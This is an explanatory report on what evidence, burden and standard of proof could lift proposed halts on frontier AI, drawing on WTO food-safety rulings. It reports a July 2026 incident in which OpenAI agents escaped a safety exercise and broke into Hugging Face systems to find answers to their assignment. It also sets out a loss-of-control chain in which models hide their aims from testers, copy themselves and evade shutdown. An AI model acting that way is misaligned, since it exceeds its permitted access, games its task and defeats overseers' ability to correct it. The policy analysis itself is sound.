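# What standard of scientific proof could end a conditional halt on AI development

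## Proposals to halt AI development until it is shown to be safe

A conditional halt is a ban or pause on developing a technology that ends or loosens when a stated condition, called the lifting condition, is met. Scientists and governments have stopped work on other technologies on such terms, including some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Since 2025, researchers, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed conditional halts on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These proposals raise partly scientific and partly legal questions about what evidence would be strong enough to end the halt, who would have to produce it, and who would judge it. Few of the proposals address these questions in much detail. Courts and trade tribunals have had to settle similar questions about hormones in beef, genetically modified crops, pesticides and benzene.

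The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability, though definitions differ somewhat on the threshold. The main fear behind them is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and becomes too capable for people to correct. Alignment researchers try to prevent this.

### Four proposals and what would end them

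The shortest proposal is a one-sentence statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the work has "strong public buy-in" and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will carry it out "safely and controllably" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

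Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a treaty for such a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

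Two bills in the US Congress take different approaches. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, the buildings that house the computers companies use to train and run their models. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which they summarize as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

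| Proposal | What ends the halt | Who decides | Evidence named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public buy-in | Nobody named | Agreement among scientists | Hardin |
| Draft international agreement | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | An Executive Council, at first the US and China | Solutions to the critical alignment problems | Scher and colleagues |
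| Data center bill, March 2026 | Congress passes laws on product safety, workers' gains and data centers' local effects, and expressly ends the moratorium | Congress | None | U.S. Senate |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026: pause on advanced AI | A new federal regulator is running and has rules and model reviews | The regulator, once Congress creates it | None for ending the pause; reviews of models afterwards | Sanders and Casar |
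| Superintelligence bill: ban on superintelligence | Nothing, the ban is permanent | – | – | Sanders and Casar |

Only some of these conditions are scientific. The statement's demand for consensus is one of them, because it depends on what researchers believe about safety and why. But the signatories seem to want different amounts of proof. In remarks that Hardin collects, Bengio calls for scientists to determine how to build systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, describes the same sentence as a call for "adequate safety measures" and says that it is not a ban in the usual sense. A developer could plausibly meet Russell's demand with good engineering and good records, but Bengio's, taken literally, would require something close to a proof that harm is impossible.

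The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also aims to hold off superintelligence until the critical alignment problems are solved, which they think could take decades. Its numerical limits apply only to training during the halt, and parties could change them once the agreement is in force. The researchers write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set the limits low. The open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, trained with roughly 4 and 5 × 10^24 operations, already exceed the upper limit. Because better algorithms make a model of any given size more capable over time, the coalition would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. It would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 top-grade AI chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent) outside monitored facilities. People could continue to use existing models.

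The superintelligence bill would end the pause once a department exists, has written rules and has set up a way to review models. This could happen without anyone learning anything new about whether frontier AI is safe. That question would come up later, when a developer applies for permission. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, and a scientific board would advise the department. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

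Definitions matter under this bill because it sets no condition for lifting the ban on a system that counts as superintelligent. The Future of Life Institute reserves the word for AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar set a lower bar, including any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If a regulator agreed with that description, it might have to treat the model as permanently banned rather than paused. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government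 Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the head of the new department would also define "advanced" AI and could move the threshold as the technology advances.

The remaining conditions, including public buy-in, are political. The institute published a US poll alongside its statement to show how far off public buy-in is. In the poll, 64 percent of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. Hardin does not say what poll result would count as "strong" support.

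The data center bill sets almost entirely political conditions for ending its moratorium. Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the federal government reviews AI products and approves them as "safe and effective" before release. Those laws would also have to spread the economic gains to workers, protect consumers from higher electricity bills, let affected communities reject a data center, and secure union jobs at those that companies build. Even then, the moratorium would continue until one of the laws expressly terminated it. An undisputed demonstration that frontier AI is safe would therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient to end the halt. The moratorium would also produce little evidence about safety. The bill requires the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on matters such as water use, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, but not on how the models behave.

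Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. The Senate sent the data center bill to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version, H.R. 9442. After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill's passage at a press conference on November 17, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Some Republicans are sympathetic. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has called for his own data center moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), though much of his case rests on electricity prices.

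The superintelligence bill is now House bill 10538. When its sponsors unveiled it in September, it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). By mid-November, Wilkins said the bill was gaining momentum but that moderate Democrats' support was still uncertain. If Congress doesn't pass the two bills before its term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

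### Slower development without a halt

Some people who take the risks seriously oppose a halt and want slower development instead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made this case in two essays. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change of pace. The first is that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which has sped up the whole field since about the summer of 2026. The second is a July 2026 incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a safety exercise and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. The incident did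 little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over much of the internet.

As Amodei uses the word, "pacing" means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not require training to stop. Under the plan, companies would first give those evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. The steps need not come strictly in that order.

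In the September essay, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers first asked for one, because the models of that time could not deceive, cheat or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about how such behavior arises. He thinks today's models can do these things, and that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a halt that comes too early may keep researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. The draft treaty would partly avoid this problem because existing models would remain available for study, but tests on them may not carry over to the much stronger models that the treaty would prevent.

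In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build it first and that its benefits are great. Amodei also believes that companies can build AI safely, with risks that are never zero but can be very small, and says Anthropic would stop if its leaders came to believe they could not. Development would therefore continue unless the developer became convinced it was dangerous, whereas the Future of Life Institute's statement would prohibit it until scientists were convinced it was safe. The essay also outlines legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors, so that the process never runs without human guidance, and would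 regulate the pace of frontier development more generally.

Anthropic has imposed a small halt on itself by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei explains that the company decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if needed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). When a new model advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on making later models more capable.

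Like a conditional halt, the delay depends on a condition and could be extended. But Anthropic set the standard, produces the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough. The company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who could make that judgment easier for outsiders to check, but the decision would remain with the company.

Critics of the essays doubt that the time is anywhere near enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international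 slowdown. Development would resume, slowly, only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, so the condition for lifting this pause is diplomatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes a year or two would bring a great deal of progress, while Lifland expects alignment to need many years. There is no agreed way to measure how much of the problem remains, which also makes it hard to write a scientific condition for lifting a halt.

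### Burdens, standards and two ways to be wrong

Lawyers have terms for the choices these proposals leave open. To illustrate them, suppose a town council closes a lake after several swimmers fall ill, and the owner of a lakeside campsite wants it reopened.

The council hires a biologist, who samples the water, identifies a bacterium and estimates that two of every thousand swimmers would get sick. This is a risk assessment, a scientific evaluation of what harm could occur and how likely it is. The biologist can't determine by sampling whether two in a thousand is too many. The council has to choose its level of protection, which is the amount of risk it will accept, and it may choose zero.

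The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. Suppose the next samples from the lake are ambiguous. The lake stays shut if the campsite owner bears the burden, but opens if the council does. The standard of proof is separate and sets how strong the evidence must be. One clean sample might be enough, or the council might require clean samples for a whole summer. An owner with a month of clean results may have a prima facie case, which means enough evidence to win unless the other side answers it, perhaps by showing that the owner never sampled near the beach.

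If the owner sues, the court needs a standard of review, a rule about how closely it re-examines the council's scientific judgment. The judge could hear the biologists' evidence and decide independently whether the water is safe. Or the judge could ask only whether the council's biologist used real data and reasoned sensibly from them. Under that second standard, the closure may stand even if the judge would have opened the lake.

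The precautionary principle is the idea that protection against serious harm need not wait for full scientific certainty. It allows a council to close a lake over suspected contamination before laboratory tests have found anything, but it is much less helpful for deciding when to reopen it.

Anyone who decides whether to end a halt on AI development can err by lifting it when development is unsafe or by keeping it when development is safe. Requiring stricter proof of safety makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

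The standard of proof depends on how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the technology is unsafe, H the harm from wrongly lifting the halt, and D the loss from wrongly keeping it. The expected loss is p × H from lifting the halt and (1 − p) × D from keeping it, so lifting is the better choice when p is below D / (D + H). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and the decision-maker need only think the technology is more likely to be safe than unsafe. If wrongly lifting the halt is 99 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

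Advocates of a halt put the harm, H, very high. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and note that nuclear regulators demand stringent measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. On the simple formula, anyone who refuses to lift a halt at 10 percent is treating the harm as at least nine times the loss from delay. These researchers surely think the ratio is far larger, because extinction is permanent, while people can review a halt the following year with better evidence.

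Amodei's argument mainly concerns D. The September essay mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and delaying any treatment that AI might speed up would cause similar losses. The worry about authoritarian states is a more fundamental problem for the formula, which assumes that keeping the halt avoids H. That assumption fails if someone outside the halt builds the dangerous system anyway. The researchers behind the draft treaty accept this. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they want every country to join the agreement. Amodei agrees that rivals would catch up, but he doubts that a halt can be made to work and so prefers a slower race.

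None of this gives an actual value for p, or a way for an official to decide which evidence to believe when experts disagree about it. The most useful material for that comes from institutions that have had to rule on contested science when real restrictions depended on the ruling.

### The World Trade Organization and the SPS Agreement

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main treaties on trade among its more than 160 members. A government that thinks another has broken one of these treaties can take the dispute to a panel. Either side could once appeal to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body, but it has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a case must change its measure or risk authorized trade retaliation. One of the treaties, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary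 and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), covers restrictions that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as contaminated food, pests and diseases. Each government may choose its own level of protection, but it must base the restriction on a risk assessment and may not maintain it without "sufficient scientific evidence", except temporarily while there is too little evidence to assess the risk.

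These rules have produced the richest body of rulings on how much science a restriction needs. Governments have had to defend product bans before panels that consulted scientific experts, and the panels have explained at length what the studies showed, which side had to prove what, and how far they would defer to a government's own scientists. The rulings would not directly bind an AI halt, because the SPS Agreement covers only food, animal and plant health, and a cap on training runs protects against none of the dangers it lists. Some AI proposals do affect trade, such as the data center bill, which would forbid the export of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. A challenge to that ban would fall under other WTO treaties, which have their own exceptions for health and national security. The evidence also differs. In most food disputes, people somewhere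 have eaten the product for years, so scientists can study what happened to them, while a halt on superintelligence concerns systems that its supporters want nobody to build yet.

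## The risk assessment a trade restriction must rest on

Article 2.2 of the SPS Agreement requires governments to have sufficient scientific evidence for a restriction, to base it on scientific principles, and to apply it only as far as necessary to protect life or health. Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment suited to the circumstances, and Article 5.7 contains the exception for temporary restrictions. The casebook *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho et al., 2017) reprints the treaty with long extracts from the first major ruling on it.

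Annex A of the treaty defines a risk assessment in two ways. For additives, contaminants, toxins and disease organisms in food, the assessor evaluates the "potential for adverse effects" on health. For pests and diseases, the assessor evaluates how likely they are to enter the importing country, establish themselves or spread there, and how much biological and economic damage would follow. The assessor must do this pest and disease evaluation for each protective measure the government might apply.

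Both definitions lead to roughly the same three steps. The assessor identifies the harm, its cause, and whom or what it would hurt, then evaluates how likely it is. Finally, the government must show that its measure follows from the result. For example, if assessors found that a pesticide on a fruit was dangerous only above a certain residue level, the government could easily defend a limit on residues but would struggle to defend a ban on the fruit. The government may rely on an assessment by another government or an international organization instead of carrying out its own.

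### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Communities, as the European Union was then known in trade disputes, banned the use of growth hormones in cattle and the import of meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones, challenged the ban at the WTO. The dispute covered three natural hormones (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone, zeranol and melengestrol acetate). A panel ruled against the ban in 1997. In January 1998 the Appellate Body agreed that the ban broke Article 5.1 but rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

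The dispute was partly about how large a risk has to be. George Lucier, a scientist the panel consulted, estimated the cancer risk from the treated meat at between zero and one in a million. The panel decided that this statistical range did not amount to a "scientifically identified risk". The Europeans protested that the panel was forcing governments to put a number on every danger. The Appellate Body replied that the treaty sets no minimum amount of risk, and that assessors may consider matters they cannot quantify in a laboratory.

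The Appellate Body did, however, agree with the panel that theoretical uncertainty is not the kind of risk a government is supposed to assess. This uncertainty always remains, because science can never prove that a substance will never harm anyone. A very small risk can therefore justify a ban if there is evidence for it, but the mere impossibility of ruling a risk out cannot. A halt on AI that ended only when scientists had excluded every conceivable failure would rest on this theoretical uncertainty, and no evidence could ever end it.

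The panel and the Appellate Body also disagreed about what it means to base a measure on an assessment. The panel wanted proof that European officials had taken the studies into account when they adopted or kept the ban. It also checked whether the scientific conclusions behind the ban matched those in the studies. The Appellate Body held that officials' state of mind was irrelevant and that an exact match was unnecessary. The treaty requires a "rational relationship", meaning that the results of the assessment must reasonably support the measure. A government can defend an old ban with newer research, and in some circumstances with the views of a qualified minority of scientists.

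The European evidence failed even this more generous test. Most of the studies of hormone residues in meat concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The Europeans put more weight on 1987 monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer and on articles by individual scientists. These showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but they did not evaluate the residues left in meat when farmers use the hormones to make cattle grow. The Appellate Body therefore found them relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand".

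Lucier's estimate was specific to the treated meat. It failed because he had not carried out or supervised any studies of hormone residues in such meat, and the Appellate Body would not let one expert's opinion override the work of scientists who had. The estimate's small size was not the problem. On melengestrol acetate, the Europeans had offered almost no evidence.

The Europeans' remaining argument was that farmers might misuse hormones, by giving too much or injecting them in the wrong place, and that inspectors might not notice. The panel had excluded such dangers from risk assessment because it saw them as a matter for policy. The Appellate Body called that exclusion a fundamental legal error, because a risk assessment should cover the risk in "human societies as they actually exist". But nobody had assessed the risk of misuse. A European Parliament inquiry had looked into abuse of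 hormones in the 1980s, but the Europeans did not give the panel the underlying studies. A paper from a 1995 conference offered a theoretical framework for analyzing abuse and weak controls, but did not investigate what happened on American or Canadian farms or at European borders. The Appellate Body called it, at best, the beginning of an assessment.

### Likelihood, zero risk and proportion

Later in 1998 the Appellate Body ruled on Australia's ban on fresh, chilled and frozen salmon, which Canada had challenged. Australia feared that imported fish would infect its own stocks. A 1996 government report had identified 24 diseases that ocean-caught Pacific salmon might carry and discussed the damage they could do. The panel accepted the report as a risk assessment because it contained some evaluation of likelihood. The Appellate Body disagreed. It held that a risk assessment must evaluate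 how probable it is that a disease will enter the country, in words or numbers. Showing that a disease could enter is not enough, and neither is "some" evaluation of likelihood. Australia's report also listed several ways to treat or inspect the fish but did not properly compare how much each would reduce the risk.

The same ruling gives governments wide freedom to choose their level of protection, including zero risk. The WTO's Appellate Body called this choice the government's prerogative and distinguished it from the measure, which is only the instrument for reaching the chosen level. The panel had missed this distinction when it inferred Australia's level of protection from its existing rules. Australia had declared a "very conservative" level that expressly allowed some risk, although its ban on fresh salmon left none.

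A government must state its chosen level of protection precisely enough for a tribunal to check whether a milder measure would achieve it, though it doesn't have to use a number. If the statement is too vague, the tribunal may infer the level from the measure instead. Under Article 5.6, a milder alternative must be feasible, achieve that level and restrict trade significantly less. The Appellate Body could not complete this test in the salmon case because nobody had established how much protection each alternative would give.

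Japan's restrictions on American apples raised the issue of proportion. Japan wanted to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. It accepted only chlorine-treated apples from disease-free orchards that had three inspections a year and a disease-free buffer zone of 500 metres. The WTO appeal report of 2003 recounts how a panel traced the route the bacteria would have to take. The panel found that mature apples without symptoms were unlikely to be infected, and that the bacteria were unlikely to survive on packing crates. Even if an infected apple arrived, the bacteria would still have to reach a living host plant, which the panel thought unlikely and no experiment had demonstrated.

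Japan argued that exporters make mistakes, and pointed to moth larvae found in apples shipped from Washington State to Taiwan in 2002. The panel agreed that Japan could take such errors into account, and it found that bacteria in an infected apple could survive the journey. But it judged the overall risk negligible and the measure "clearly disproportionate" to it, and therefore concluded that the measure had no rational relationship to the evidence. The Appellate Body upheld the finding under Article 2.2, according to the case summary *Japan – Apples*. Japan's 1999 risk assessment failed separately under Article 5.1, partly because it covered how fire blight might arrive on many kinds of plant without evaluating apples on their own.

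This is hard to reconcile with the freedom to choose zero risk. If a government may refuse any risk at all, even a tiny one would seem to justify strict controls. The rulings may be consistent if the evidence on apples was so weak that it hardly rose above theoretical uncertainty, because Japan would then have had almost no risk to refuse. But the panel did not give that explanation, and it's unclear where a small but real risk becomes negligible.

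### Mexico's genetically engineered corn

A more recent case directly tested the choice of zero risk. In February 2023, Mexico's president issued a decree banning genetically engineered corn in dough and tortillas and ordering government agencies to phase it out gradually in animal feed and other foods. The United States challenged both parts under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a regional trade treaty whose rules on food and plant health are based heavily on the SPS Agreement. In December 2024, a panel upheld all seven US claims that Mexico had broken the agreement.

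Mexico said it had chosen a zero-risk level of protection. It argued that the corn could contain harmful proteins and residues of the weedkiller glyphosate, and that Mexicans were unusually exposed because they eat corn every day. The panel accepted that Mexico could aim for zero risk, but only if an appropriate risk assessment supported that choice.

Mexico's evidence was a database of scientific materials. The panel found that nobody had analyzed the contents and that Mexico had not identified the experts who compiled them. Those experts had not singled out particular hazards, described how each might cause harm, or estimated how much of it people would consume. They also had not addressed the assessments Mexican regulators had relied on to authorize genetically engineered corn in earlier years. Mexico's point about diet was potentially a good one, since assessors in other countries may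 have assumed that people eat much less corn than Mexicans do. But Mexico needed a study of how much of each suspected hazard Mexicans were eating and what that amount would do to them.

This failure also decided most of the other claims. Because Mexico had no risk assessment, the panel saw no evidence that its measures rested on scientific principles, and no way for it to have limited them to what was necessary. This reasoning goes further than the wording of the USMCA, which lists these as separate duties. The panel also ruled against Mexico's planned phase-out because the plan alone could affect the market, even though it had no timetable and depended on further studies. By that reasoning, a government might have to justify a future halt on AI development as soon as it announced one.

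Mexico declared both measures ineffective in February 2025, according to the US trade representative's statement *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (USTR, 2025), but it did so without changing its position on the science. *Mexico’s constitutional amendment bans plantings of GMO corn* (Wise, 2025), an account sympathetic to Mexico, reports that the government publicly disagreed with the ruling. In March 2025 Mexico amended its constitution to prohibit farmers from growing genetically engineered corn, which it had long prevented in practice. The amendment also requires every other use of the corn to be evaluated so that it is "free of threats" to biosafety, health and Mexico's biocultural heritage (Diario Oficial, *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones*, 2025).

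The ban on growing the corn has no condition for lifting it. The rule for other uses does, but the condition, freedom from threats, could mean low risk or no risk, and the text doesn't specify which. The cultivation ban has lasted, and in September 2026 the head of the seed company Bayer in Mexico said it had not hurt the business because Bayer had directed its research there toward conventional hybrids, as Malacara (2026) reports in *La prohibición del maíz transgénico no frenó a Bayer en México*. The US Department of Agriculture expects Mexico's corn imports to reach records in 2026 and 2027, according to El Economista's *México batirá récord de importaciones de maíz en 2026 y 2027* (2026).

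### Do the tribunals ask too much of science?

Peel (2004), in *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, argues that WTO tribunals leave scientists to settle questions about acceptable risk that science cannot answer. American and European courts mostly defer to regulators who must weigh uncertain science against what the public will tolerate. WTO tribunals say they respect such choices, Peel writes, but keep returning to the views of scientists. Peel argues that this is because a national court can draw on its society's shared values when it decides whether a restriction is reasonable, while a world trade tribunal has no comparable values and so uses science, which looks neutral.

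The Mexican case, two decades later, fits this criticism quite well. The panel left Mexico free to choose zero risk but made that choice of little use without a formal assessment. A poorer country might have trouble paying for one, although it can use an assessment done elsewhere if the conditions are similar enough.

Defenders of the rules answer that health restrictions are a convenient disguise for protectionism. In an introduction to the treaty that Weiler and colleagues reprint, WTO staff warned that such restrictions are especially deceptive barriers to trade because they are technical. Australia, for example, banned salmon but admitted herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which could also carry disease, as Atik (2004) notes in *The Weakest Link*. The Appellate Body concluded that this difference in treatment amounted to a disguised restriction on trade.

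Australia could still protect itself after the ruling. It lifted the ban in July 1999 and replaced it with import rules based on new risk analyses. Canada challenged those rules too, but according to Taylor, a panel upheld all but one provision. Taylor takes this outcome as evidence that governments can protect health under the treaty.

The reply works less well for hormones. The panel in that case suspected disguised protectionism because Europe tolerated natural hormones in eggs and broccoli at higher levels than the residues in treated meat. The Appellate Body thought the comparison absurd, since no government could sensibly ban eggs and broccoli, and it overturned the panel's finding of disguised protectionism. Europe still lost because it had no risk assessment that supported the ban. As Neven and Weiler (2006) point out in *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples*, the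 rules apply even where a government has neither discriminated nor protected its own producers, so a sincere government can break them if its evidence is weak.

The worry about protectionism is weaker for AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bind the United States and China first, and they have the most to lose commercially from a halt. A tribunal would have more reason to suspect protectionism if a government stopped foreign developers but exempted its own.

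### A risk assessment for an AI halt

If the draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations had to pass the same three steps, the coalition's governments would have to defend it with a risk assessment of loss of control, a situation in which people cannot stop a misaligned AI system.

To identify the harm, the assessors would need to say which systems they mean. "Advanced AI" would be too broad, much as "hormones" was. They might specify general-purpose models trained above the limit, running as agents with access to the internet and to their developer's computers. They would also have to describe the damage and say who would suffer it.

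For the second step, they could follow the method of the fire blight panel and break the danger into a chain of events.

| Link in the chain | What the assessors would evaluate | Evidence specific enough to count |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended aims | How often training at this scale produces a model with aims its developers did not want | Experiments with the training methods companies actually use |
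| Missed warning | How often developers would fail to notice before release | Trials in which testers search for aims that colleagues have planted in a model |
| Ability | Whether the model could copy itself, break into secure computers or hide what it is doing | Measured performance on those tasks, and how it changes with scale |
| Opportunity | What access and permissions the model would have | Records of how companies deploy and secure their models |
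| Failed recovery | Whether people would be too late or too weak to shut it down | Shutdown drills and investigations of real incidents |
| Consequences | How many people would be hurt, and whether the damage would be permanent | Mostly reasoned scenarios |

The probability of losing control is the probability of the first link multiplied by the probability of each later link, given that the earlier ones have happened. If each of the first five links had a 50 percent chance regardless of the others, the probability of all five would be 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. But a model that can hide its aims from testers can probably also hide its actions from the people monitoring it later. If the first link had a 50 percent chance and each of the other four had a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all five would be 0.5 × 0.9^4, or about 33 percent. These figures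 are invented. The assessors could use words instead of numbers, but they would still have to explain how the links depend on one another.

The third step is to connect the assessment's result to the measure. Under the salmon ruling, the assessors would also have to estimate the risk under alternatives, such as a higher limit, case-by-case approval of training runs, or the slower development with outside evaluators that Amodei favors. The governments would also have to state their level of protection. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "safely and controllably" is probably too vague to check whether an alternative achieves it. A tribunal might then infer the level from the prohibition itself and conclude that the governments aimed for zero risk.

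The limit would be hard to defend, since its drafters concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. People could also keep using the open models that already exceed it, so a challenger would ask why training another model of the same size is too dangerous. The coalition could answer that better algorithms will make future models of that size far more capable. It could support this answer with measurements of how quickly algorithms improve, but it would also have to show how much added capability is dangerous.

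Much of the other evidence for a halt resembles what Europe offered on hormones. General arguments that a capable system would resist correction are like the cancer monographs, because they describe a tendency without showing how strong it is in the systems at issue. An expert's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction is like Lucier's estimate unless research on such systems supports it. Diagrams of how control might fail, and the table above, are theoretical frameworks like the 1995 conference paper.

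The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is better evidence because it involved real frontier models and bears directly on ability and opportunity. But the agents were looking for answers to an assignment and did little damage, so the incident is much weaker evidence of whether people could recover from a determined attempt by a stronger system.

The requirement of specificity is hardest to meet for that last link. Scientists could study residues in treated beef directly, and the Europeans lost partly because most of those studies had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. Researchers could also test whether bacteria pass from an apple to a tree. But nobody can observe how people would cope with a superintelligent system until someone builds one, which the halt exists to prevent. Assessors can study today's models and extrapolate, but a challenger would say, with some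 justification, that the results concern different systems.

Article 5.1 of the treaty calls for an assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". A tribunal could take this to mean that, for a harm without precedent, strong evidence on the earlier links and a careful argument about the last one are enough. A government could not count on that reading, because Japan lost the apples case partly for lack of proof of the final step. However, researchers had studied fire blight for many years, so their failure to find a case of transmission through fruit was informative. The absence of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence is almost no evidence either way, since no such system has existed.

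A halt confined to agents like those that escaped would therefore have a much better chance of passing than a general ban on superintelligence, even though the ban is meant to prevent greater harm. A company that wanted the halt lifted would also need specific evidence. Its record with earlier models would be general evidence, so it would need an assessment of the model it planned to train, with the access it planned to give that model.

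## Temporary restrictions while the evidence is insufficient

A government that cannot yet carry out an adequate risk assessment may still restrict a product for a time. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement permits this, and lawyers call the result a provisional measure. The article is the nearest thing in the treaty to the precautionary principle, which the Appellate Body has otherwise refused to accept as an excuse for breaking the treaty's rules. It sets four requirements:

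- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the measure on the pertinent information it has, which may include what other governments and international organizations do.
- The government seeks the additional information it needs for "a more objective assessment of risk".
- The government reviews the measure in the light of that information within a reasonable period of time.

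In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government must meet all of these requirements to rely on Article 5.7. If it fails to meet any one of them, its measure must satisfy the ordinary rule on risk assessments.

### Japan's tests for each variety of fruit

That ruling came in *Japan – Agricultural Products II*, which resembles an argument about a conditional halt more closely than most trade cases do, because the United States challenged how Japan lifted its ban rather than the ban itself. Japan had prohibited eight American products since 1950, including apples, cherries and walnuts, to keep out the codling moth. The United States accepted that the moth was a serious pest and that Japan did not have it.

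An exporter could get an exemption by proving that a treatment, usually fumigation with methyl bromide, protected Japan as well as the ban did. Japan then lifted the ban only for the variety tested, so an exporter who had proved the treatment on one variety of apple had to run more tests before shipping another.

Japan defended this requirement with small-scale tests in which the gas had worked somewhat differently on different varieties. The three experts who advised the WTO panel doubted that variety was the cause. The fumigation chamber might have leaked, or some of the fruit might have been riper. In one study, some of the apples had been in storage for a month and others for three. Nobody could point to a case, in Japan or elsewhere, where a treatment approved for one variety had to be changed to work on another. The panel found too little evidence to support the requirement for four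 of the products, and Japan fell back on Article 5.7.

The panel never decided whether the evidence was insufficient or whether Japan had an adequate basis for acting, because Japan had not met the requirements to search for information and carry out a review. The parties still argued both points. The United States said the evidence was ample, since uniform treatments had worked on every variety Japan had admitted. Japan replied that nobody had shown they would work on the rest, and offered the differences in its tests as the available information. One of the experts, Ducom, found neither side convincing and thought extending the results to all varieties was no more scientific than Japan's opposite assumption.

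Japan said that it was seeking information because it learned something from the data each exporter had to submit with an application. The panel agreed that a government may learn from experience in this way. But the exporters and Japan's own research station had designed their studies to satisfy the requirement, and none examined whether the requirement made sense, that is, whether variety affected the treatment. The Appellate Body held that a government only has to "seek" information, not obtain a particular result, but the information it seeks must be germane to a risk assessment.

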